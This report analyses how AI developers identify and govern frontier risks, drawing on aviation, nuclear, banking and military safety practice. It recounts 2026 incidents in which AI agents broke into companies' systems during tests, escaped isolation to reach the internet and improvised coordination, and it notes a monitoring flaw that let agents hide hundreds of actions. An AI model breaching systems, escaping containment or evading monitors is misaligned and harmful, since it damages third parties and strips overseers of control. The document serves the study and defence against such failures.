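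Fear of losing customers may be exaggerated. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*) that the company had lost no customers and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He had a clear interest in saying so and spoke before the Google incidents became public, but OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with Irregular.

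Google thought it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini stopped in all three cases, but only after it had broken into the companies' systems. Even if Google was satisfied with its model, other developers could have learned from the failure to isolate the test.

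### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way of warning TWA's.

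The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill this gap. The FAA funds it but NASA runs it, so pilots do not report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. NASA removes names before sharing reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

There is good evidence that such protection makes people report more. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 protecting air traffic controllers who reported mistakes, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. It is much harder to show that reporting prevents crashes. A joint government and industry team estimated that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, but better equipment and training also contributed. Voluntary reports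 also can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens, because people choose what to report.

A similar system for AI could have helped the OpenAI staff who saw agents reach the internet in May, but it would not have helped with Claude's break-in in April, because no person knew about it. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, since there are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A report that described the kind of model and the contractor running the test might immediately identify the company. The nuclear industry's INPO, which shares incident reports among all the American plants, may be a better example for such a small group to follow.

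### New deadlines and promises

In September OpenAI set deadlines for disclosing incidents. An aide to an Australian minister, summarising press reports, wrote that OpenAI would publish cases that were ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Which deadline applies therefore depends on who decides whether an investigation is minor. If the 12-business-day deadline had run from 12 August, when OpenAI logged the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, nearly two weeks before it told Australia.

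OpenAI also promised to agree with outside testers on clearer rules for when each must notify the other. Irregular is developing testing standards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Anthropic plans to check its contractors more closely and monitor test transcripts continuously. Australia's government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Of these measures, the transcript monitoring most directly addresses the longest delay in Anthropic's case, the three months before anyone noticed.

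## How AI companies decide which risks to look for

OpenAI's monitoring of model behaviour did not cover the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Frontier developers choose a few areas of ability in advance and list them in a document called a frontier safety policy. They then decide which precautions a model needs by estimating its abilities in those areas. A danger that lies outside them, or is spread thinly across several, may lead to no extra precautions.

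### How a frontier safety policy works

A company first lists risk domains, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each domain, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make severe harm much more likely. Staff test whether a new model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds in each domain. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might be at this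 level. It began using software to monitor all use of Astra and kept much of the work on it paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

The tests are approximations. OpenAI describes them in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written to meet Californian and European rules. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score is only a reason for staff to look more closely, for instance by having human experts probe the model. OpenAI also treats a one-off result as the minimum a model can do, since better tools may reveal more capability.

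Thresholds let companies reserve resource-intensive safeguards for the models that need them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. Monitoring a harmless model this way would be wasteful, but leaving it out is safe only if the company has judged the model's abilities correctly.

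### What three companies list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also set thresholds by domain.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement; the second policy adds manipulation, loss of control, and nuclear and radiological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
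| How a new domain gets in | It must meet five criteria | Executives propose a change and the board approves it | Staff look for plausible paths to severe harm and work out which abilities each needs |
| Combinations | Loss-of-control levels combine autonomy and deception | One threshold combines four conditions, and regular reports assess overall risk | One path may need several abilities, but thresholds are set by domain |
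| Several agents together | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its models broke into three organisations during tests. The company limits this policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and covers other legal duties in separate documents. Since February 2026, it has also treated much of what should happen after a threshold is reached as a recommendation for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow that recommendation alone.

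According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI lists a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A risk that nobody has learned to test for is not measurable, so it is left off the list however serious it may be.

OpenAI lists some of these risks as "Research Categories" while it develops tests for them. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* included long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in this list. The main risks involved in the Hugging Face breach 15 months later seem to have been these two and hacking. OpenAI had named all three, but hacking was the only one it tracked and had set a threshold for.

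A company can also remove a risk domain from its list. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The company said it would handle persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The second policy included manipulation again, but without any levels to test against. OpenAI argues that influence operations are easier to catch in use than to predict from a test. This is reasonable because a campaign depends on accounts and audiences as well as the model, but it means the company has no score for manipulation before release.

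Anthropic comes closest to having a threshold for interacting risks. Its threshold for misaligned AI requires that people rely heavily on a system, and that the system has extensive access to sensitive assets and moderate abilities to act autonomously and to deceive. Reliance and access depend on how people use the model, so a company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without further training. Testing the model by itself would not detect that change.

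### Who puts the domains together

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in other teams. Constantin concluded in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

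Jain can therefore combine what they know, but having a manager in common is only a weak guarantee that this will happen. Boeing's chief project engineer, for example, approved the MCAS redesign without knowing that it relied on one sensor. OpenAI has not said whether anyone is specifically assigned to look for interactions between the subjects.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain how it chose which threats to assess, and must judge the overall level of risk as well as each threat separately. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the whole document.

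Outside reviewers may see less of it. Anthropic allows different reviewers to read different sections, as long as someone reads each one. A biologist and a specialist in AI deception could each approve their own section without checking how the two fit together. In July 2026 Anthropic also stopped promising the complete text to all employees with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200. The company says some of the information is highly sensitive, which is the usual, and a fair, reason for compartmentalisation.

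### A model below every threshold

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to attack 200 water companies, once each. To succeed, the model has to get into a company's network and then take control of the important systems. It is fairly good at both talking employees into giving it access and hacking once inside. The invented figures below compare it with two models that each have only one of these abilities.

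| Model | Gets in | Takes control once inside | Succeeds per attempt | Succeeds at least once in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking only | 0.01% | 40% | 0.004% | 0.8% |
| Persuasion only | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 1% |
| Both | 5% | 40% | 2% | 98% |

Together, the two abilities would create a risk of 98 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), because each supplies what the other lacks. An assessor who studied them separately and added the results would put the risk at just under 2 per cent.

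The model would stay below both thresholds only if each test left out the other ability. A hacking test might use a network with no employees to deceive. A persuasion test might measure whether people change their political opinions, which has little to do with whether they would give a stranger access to a network. To hack a company by deceiving its employees, the model would also need a way to contact them and the freedom to use both abilities in the same task.

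The attempts must also be cheap and roughly independent. If the first ten companies noticed the calls and warned the other 190, the chance of success would fall sharply. The model must add to what criminals can already do, since people have been tricking employees out of passwords for decades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more general point that evidence for one step in a path to disaster does not automatically support the whole path.

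OpenAI's policy might catch this model. The second of its three levels for cyberattacks covers models that automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", and that description doesn't exclude deceiving staff. The gap would then be in the test rather than the threshold, and testers who know how real break-ins happen could close it just by adding simulated employees to the network.

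Less familiar combinations of abilities are harder to anticipate. If each of four domains contains ten abilities, there are 600 pairs that combine abilities from different domains (6 pairs of domains × 10 × 10), and somebody has to decide which are worth testing. Even with only two scenarios for infectious disease, Britain's pandemic planners overlooked the possibilities between them.

### The European Code of Practice

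The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories always to assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks, meaning ways the most capable models could do large-scale harm across the EU.

A company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, decides which are systemic, and develops scenarios for those.

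Under the Code, companies should also consider whether one risk could set off others, and its possible sources of risk include AI systems colluding or coming into conflict. In principle, a signatory should therefore have considered something like the cooperation between OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI says it searches broadly for risks, drawing on its own research, academics, other experts, industry bodies and governments. The published result is the same four risks that the Code specifies. OpenAI does not list the other candidates it considered or explain why it rejected them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the search was thorough. Its definition of severe harm gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. That example fits a sudden disaster much better than gradual harm to public mental health, which the Code mentions as a possible systemic risk.

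Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, about two months after the Code was published. The timing suggests that the Code's list of specified risks had some influence, but DeepMind had already been researching manipulation. The framework's five domains also resemble the Code's four risks plus AI research. Companies give the AI Office fuller documents than they publish, so they may have searched for risks more widely than the public versions show.

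### Searching without a list

Open-ended risk identification means looking for risks without starting from a fixed list of categories. In February 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, a French non-profit, proposed a way to make it part of ordinary risk management. A company would first review the literature for known risks. It would then ask internal and external testers to look for dangerous behaviour in any domain, which the researchers call open-ended red teaming. For each worrying discovery, analysts would work out step by step how it could lead to harm.

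The open search adds to the list rather than replacing it, and any serious risk it finds would get its own threshold, tests and safeguards. The researchers recommend doing much of this work before the final training run, when changing plans is easier and there is less pressure to release the model.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a more structured search in April 2025, adapted from methods used in nuclear power. Analysts work through a broad classification of what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and ask how each could contribute to harm. They trace how harm could arise by working forwards from the system's abilities and backwards from the harm. This leaves less room to find unexpected risks than free exploration does, but two teams using it are more likely to examine the same risks.

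OpenAI's policy once included a continuing search for new categories of catastrophic risk, described in its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 version, defends treating unknown dangers as a separate category, "without having to identify them first".

Safeguards that work against many causes, such as the portable generators at American nuclear plants, can partly protect against a danger that nobody can describe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now believes it should train its most capable models without live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolation or contact agents they are not supposed to reach. This tests the barriers without anyone having to guess why an agent might try to cross them, though an attacking model can only find weaknesses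 within its own abilities.

### How independent raters score the search

SaferAI also rates companies' policies. In a study published in December 2025, its researchers assessed 12 policies against 65 criteria, scoring each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, as well as governance. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Google DeepMind 20.

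Failing to look systematically for unknown risks was one of the most common weaknesses. A company that matched the best of the other policies on every criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent.

However, the overall scores are a poor measure of open-ended search. The search for unknown risks makes up a fifth of SaferAI's risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so it counts for only 5% of a company's rating. SaferAI also rates what companies write, not what their staff do, using a framework it helped design. The ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face breach.

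The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes a broader safety index. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Those grades cover many other subjects, including information sharing and current harms, so they are an even weaker measure of how well a company looks for new risks.

### The case for lists

Listing specific risks makes a company's commitments easier to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes promises to test models at stated times and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. An auditor can establish whether a company tested a model's hacking ability before release much more easily than whether it looked hard enough for new risks. Repeating the same test on successive models also shows how fast an ability is growing, which exploring in a different way each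 time would not.

Anthropic's experience supports arguments both for and against flexible policies. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks, and instead asked staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. By February 2026 it had admitted that showing a model had not reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It revised the definition of its research threshold in April and July. A more flexible policy lets a company respond to new evidence, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure more room to reach a convenient answer.

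A threshold is also a weaker commitment than it looks if the company has not decided what it will do when a model reaches it. The summary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that, as of the 2025 version, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still working out some of the necessary security requirements in August 2026, when it realised that Astra might be at that level.

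The strongest practical objection to open-ended search is that nobody knows when to stop. A statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good partly solves this problem by estimating the chance that the next finding will be of a new type. If testers record 200 worrying behaviours and sort them into types, and 30 of the types have appeared only once, the estimate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 per cent. A company could agree in advance to keep searching until the estimate fell below, say, 2 per cent.

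The estimate holds only if testers keep searching in the same way. It doesn't measure how serious the next discovery would be, and it leaves out dangers that these testers would never find. But a company could publish the figure, along with who took part, how long they searched and which risks they rejected. Outsiders could then check the effort that went into the search, even if they couldn't check the result.

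### Plans that stop at the company's edge

A company that identifies a risk may still need help from other organisations to deal with it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that such policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Their triggers for action are internal to each company and "siloed by hazard category".

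One of Mengesha's examples is a cyberattack that compromises biosafety in research laboratories. Another is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The policies have no explicit triggers or procedures for either. Before the Hugging Face breach, Mengesha predicted that important conversations would first take place during a crisis. The two companies' late exchange of evidence fits that prediction.

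Mengesha attributes the gap mainly to incentives. A company that keeps staff on standby or slows its releases pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. Public plans also limit what managers can do later, and managers may not want that when competitors are moving fast.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to shut down a service they shared. Organisations with good plans could get easier access to public computing resources or government contracts, and a company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

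Nobody has tried this. A library of scenarios, like any list, can leave things out, but comparing the plans could still help with unlisted events, because knowing who can shut down a shared service is useful whatever the reason for the shutdown. Companies might also file vague plans to protect their freedom to act, and the authority would need enough expertise to notice.

A registry could also help with a problem in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in certain circumstances, such as when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a good case that they have contained catastrophic risk. But it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those circumstances apply. If competitors had to file their plans with a public authority, Anthropic would need to guess less.

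## Organisational practices proposed for AI developers

Even a company that files its plans with a public authority needs staff who can notice an emerging danger and stop the work. Researchers and regulators have proposed five practices, most borrowed from banking, aviation and the armed forces. The table matches each practice to the kinds of failure it mainly addresses. A risk may be unimagined, unpooled (someone knew about it but the decision-makers did not) or overridden (the decision-makers knew and went ahead).

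| Practice | Who does what | Mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence | Teams manage their own risks, risk specialists check the teams, and internal auditors check both | Unpooled |
| Outside audits and embedded evaluators | Independent researchers test the models and examine the company, sometimes from a desk inside it | Unimagined and unpooled |
| Safety cases | The developer argues in writing, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to train or release, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the argument | Unpooled |
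| STPA | Analysts map what controls what and look for commands that could cause harm | Unimagined |
| A named person who can stop work | One official answers for the whole system and does not report to the managers who want to release it | Overridden |

### Two papers that apply disaster research to AI

Two papers from 2026 argue that AI developers resemble the organisations behind earlier disasters. Barkett and colleagues describe four ways in which such organisations drift into danger. First, competition and deadlines force people who urge caution to prove their case. Second, people treat every success as evidence of safety. Third, division of labour hides information, and overseers grow too close to the companies they oversee. Fourth, people gradually accept faults that once alarmed them, which Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

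Because this drift happens through ordinary procedures, Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every safety process in full compliance and still cause a catastrophe. Challenger supports this claim best, because NASA held its readiness reviews and Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint through a recognised procedure. The Boeing 737 MAX supports it only in part. The rule on modified aircraft left the angle-of-attack sensors out of the assessment, but Boeing did not fully comply, since it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator. Barkett and colleagues also write that in all three of their cases people raised concerns properly and managers properly overruled them. Three Mile Island does not fit this description, because nobody overruled Bert Dunn's warning and the question went unanswered.

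They acknowledge a gap in their evidence. Safety researchers have left AI companies and the companies have rewritten their policies, but both facts are as consistent with an organisation that is learning as with one that is drifting. They suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety information or competitors' moves. The changes described earlier suggest both patterns. OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after the Hugging Face breach, whereas Anthropic decided in February 2026 that it would not follow some of its own recommendations alone. Two examples are too few to settle the question, but someone could check every published revision in the same way.

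Kroll and colleagues are more worried that good practices, such as documenting an AI system, will become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from the accounting scholar Michael Power. They ask what use a security test is if leaders release a product that fails it. They also object to making a person the last safeguard and then blaming that person. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. A company that adds human review to a system should therefore check whether the reviewer has the time and information to catch mistakes.

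Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is itself a disaster and want to focus on present systems and the people around them. This approach fits the Hugging Face breach fairly well, because OpenAI's test design and limited monitoring did much to cause it. But the agents also improvised their own ways of working together, so a study of the organisation alone would have missed part of the danger.

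### Three lines of defence

Banks have long divided risk management into three lines. At an AI developer, the research and product teams would be the first line, because they run the tests and operate the safeguards. Specialists in risk and security, the second line, would set the rules and check on those teams. Internal auditors, the third line, would examine both groups and report to the board of directors, so that the managers they criticise cannot soften the findings.

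Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, adapted the model to AI developers in 2022. He argued that it could expose risks no team covers. For example, an internal auditor at OpenAI might have asked in June 2026 which team was supposed to consider the unsolved test tasks together with the software service that all the agents shared.

The three lines model has a discouraging record in banking. The British Parliament's Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" before the financial crisis. Staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department itself changed the assumptions after a worrying stress test. These cases show that the model can fail, but not that it makes things worse, because nobody knows how the same banks would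 have done without it.

The three lines can also all miss the same problems. Suppose a company has 100 serious problems and each line misses one in five. If the lines work independently, fewer than one problem gets past all three on average (100 × 0.2³ = 0.8). But if ten of the problems are missing from the list of risks that everyone works from, all three lines miss those ten, plus about 0.7 of the other 90, so nearly 11 get through. An auditor who checks whether staff followed the safety policy will find departures from it, but will probably miss a danger that it leaves out.

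### What outsiders have found

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as the next goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

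Outside testers have already found an interacting risk that a single specialism might have missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. At first the testers thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But the team included experts in AI agents as well as in ordinary computer security, and it found that combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent produced an attack that worked about half the time.

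Outside researchers have also found weaknesses during short stays inside AI companies. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks and found several new weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. METR and Redwood Research then sent one researcher each to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

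These are good results for a few weeks' work, but they concern security flaws, which a tester can demonstrate immediately. Showing that a model will behave well is much harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less reliable as testers move from one model to several interacting agents. This matters because the Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents.

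Outside checking also remains rare in AI safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and only one person judged the papers.

### Who controls an embedded evaluator

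An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to staff and internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The agreements that followed differ greatly. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

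| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Its own assessments, without prior approval and with limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
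| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from one large training run | Terms not published in detail |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for studying the inside of models | Some general findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's four assessments could still find unimagined risks. Apollo, for example, will look for signs that training rewarded models for working against their developers. But as thezvi points out, none of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They therefore do little about overridden risks. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic does expect its evaluators to verify whether it keeps its commitments.

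Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but wants pooled or government money eventually to replace its payments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, but that critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some ties of this sort are hard to avoid because so few people have the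 right skills.

### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed or leaked into a compartment beside the wing and touched a partly insulated hot-air duct. The duct, the cooling equipment it later supplied and the refuelling system came from three stages of design, the last in the 1980s. Engineers were familiar with both fuel leaks and hot ducts, but the danger came from having them in the same place.

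The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it was acceptably safe to fly. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence had finished it the year before the fire, and it was meant to find dangers of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss for the government, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had "missed the key dangers". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was that everyone assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so the safety case became paperwork to confirm that assumption.

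Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for a related reason. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she recommends trying to show that it is unsafe.

Supporters reply that better review can fix this. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the aircraft's operators write them, and rename them "risk cases". Kroll and colleagues describe a similar proposal by the assurance specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who want sceptics to challenge an AI safety case throughout its preparation.

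The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had an independent reviewer, the defence company QinetiQ, which the Ministry of Defence had hired as an adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. A review therefore needs someone who reads the evidence, looks at the actual system and can refuse approval.

There is some evidence that such reviewers can help in AI. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 was much like a safety case, and METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model had too few respondents, and questions too poorly suited to the purpose, to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research at an earlier stage. Nobody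 caught this type of error, a missing scenario, in the Nimrod's safety case. But METR published its review in May, about three months after the report, too late to inform any decisions Anthropic had made in between.

Developers can also rely on one claim in more places than they realise. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI covers four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, that models do not try to do so even under strong tests, that they have not tried in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. If the last claim is false, the second and third become much weaker, because some attempts may have gone undetected. A reviewer who checked the four claims separately could count the same evidence more than once.

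A safety case is harder to write before training than before release, because the model doesn't exist yet and the developer can't cite its behaviour. The argument has to rest on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the run, which were the subjects that most needed an argument after the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind's policy already calls for a safety case review before the release of a model that has reached one of the policy's thresholds, and extends this to large-scale internal use.

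### STPA applied to AI agents

Before the Hugging Face breach, analysts using STPA could have drawn a diagram of how OpenAI's staff started, paused and restarted tests, and which alerts and logs they used to see what the agents were doing. The analysts could then have identified restarting a test while agents can still reach the internet as an unsafe command, and asked what information could prevent it. That question would have led them to the observations of late May, which the staff responding in July did not have.

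The agents are harder to diagram than MCAS, which could only move one part of an aircraft in two directions. An AI agent can write software, use stolen passwords and invent a way of communicating with other agents. A diagram drawn before the test would have shown no line between agents, because the designers believed each was working alone. Analysts could examine OpenAI's assumptions as well as its design by asking which connections the barriers prevent and what would happen if each barrier failed.

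Kroll and colleagues favour applying Leveson's methods to AI but list several open questions. Engineers specify an aircraft's software step by step, but an AI model learns much of its behaviour from examples, so nobody has a complete description of it to analyse. Analysts may also miss part of a social harm when they describe it in engineering terms. The more detailed an analysis looks, the more easily people will mistake it for proof that the system is safe.

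So far the evidence is mainly demonstrations. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case for AI agents and concluded that the method could reveal causes that less structured methods might miss. This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than EPRI's blind test on a nuclear plant's control system. Someone could run a similar test on the AI incidents of 2026 by giving analysts only documents written before the incidents.

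### A person who can stop the work

The fifth practice is to make one person responsible for the safety of the whole system and give that person the power to halt it. Barkett and colleagues add that the authority to halt must be separate from the authority to release, and that a project should need positive evidence of safety before it moves to the next stage. They also want managers to answer every safety objection in writing.

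The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is probably the best evidence for separating control of schedules and budgets, technical rules, and compliance checks. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. It covers the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface. The manager responsible for a submarine's schedule and budget cannot approve a departure from the technical rules unless a separate technical authority agrees, and another office checks compliance.

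Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. Kroll and colleagues count the Scorpion as part of the SUBSAFE programme and note that the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner, but the Navy says the submarine never received full certification. Better materials and training probably also contributed to the improvement, and SUBSAFE deals with a narrow physical problem that engineers understand well. The programme's record is good evidence that separate authority can stop managers from overriding a known danger, but weak evidence about dangers that nobody has identified.

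Formal authority over safety does not ensure that the person who holds it will use it well. The officer who led the Nimrod project team had formal authority over the aircraft's airworthiness, but Haddon-Cave found that the officer had handed the safety case to a subordinate and paid it too little attention. After Haddon-Cave's review, the Ministry of Defence made named individuals, called "duty holders", personally responsible for safe flying and gave them the power to suspend it. At NASA, Mulloy had clear authority over the launch constraint, but he also managed the booster project and so had a reason to keep the shuttle flying.

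Google and other large internet companies have a more mechanical way of stopping work. Their reliability engineers give each service an "error budget", which limits how long it can be down. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the team stops launching new features. Kroll and colleagues explain that leaders can usually override this, but must then justify the decision in a written review, a requirement meant to discourage overrides. Importantly, leaders commit to the rule before they know which product it will delay.

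An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for precursors to a catastrophe, such as suspending all tests of a given type after one unexplained escape. It could not set an allowable number of catastrophes, because even one would be too many.

### When the system changes after an assessment

AI systems change much faster than aircraft or reactors. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. This has already happened to some extent with METR and Redwood's assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which covered the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was expanding that system while they worked.

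If a finding has a 10 per cent chance each week of being made untrue by some change, it has about a 25 per cent chance of still holding after 13 weeks (0.9¹³) and about a 6 per cent chance after 26. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so at this invented rate most such findings would be out of date before the next report. Findings about the organisation should last longer, because companies change who approves a release less often than they change the model. The comparison with NASA and Boeing is therefore stronger for authority and communication than for technical tests.

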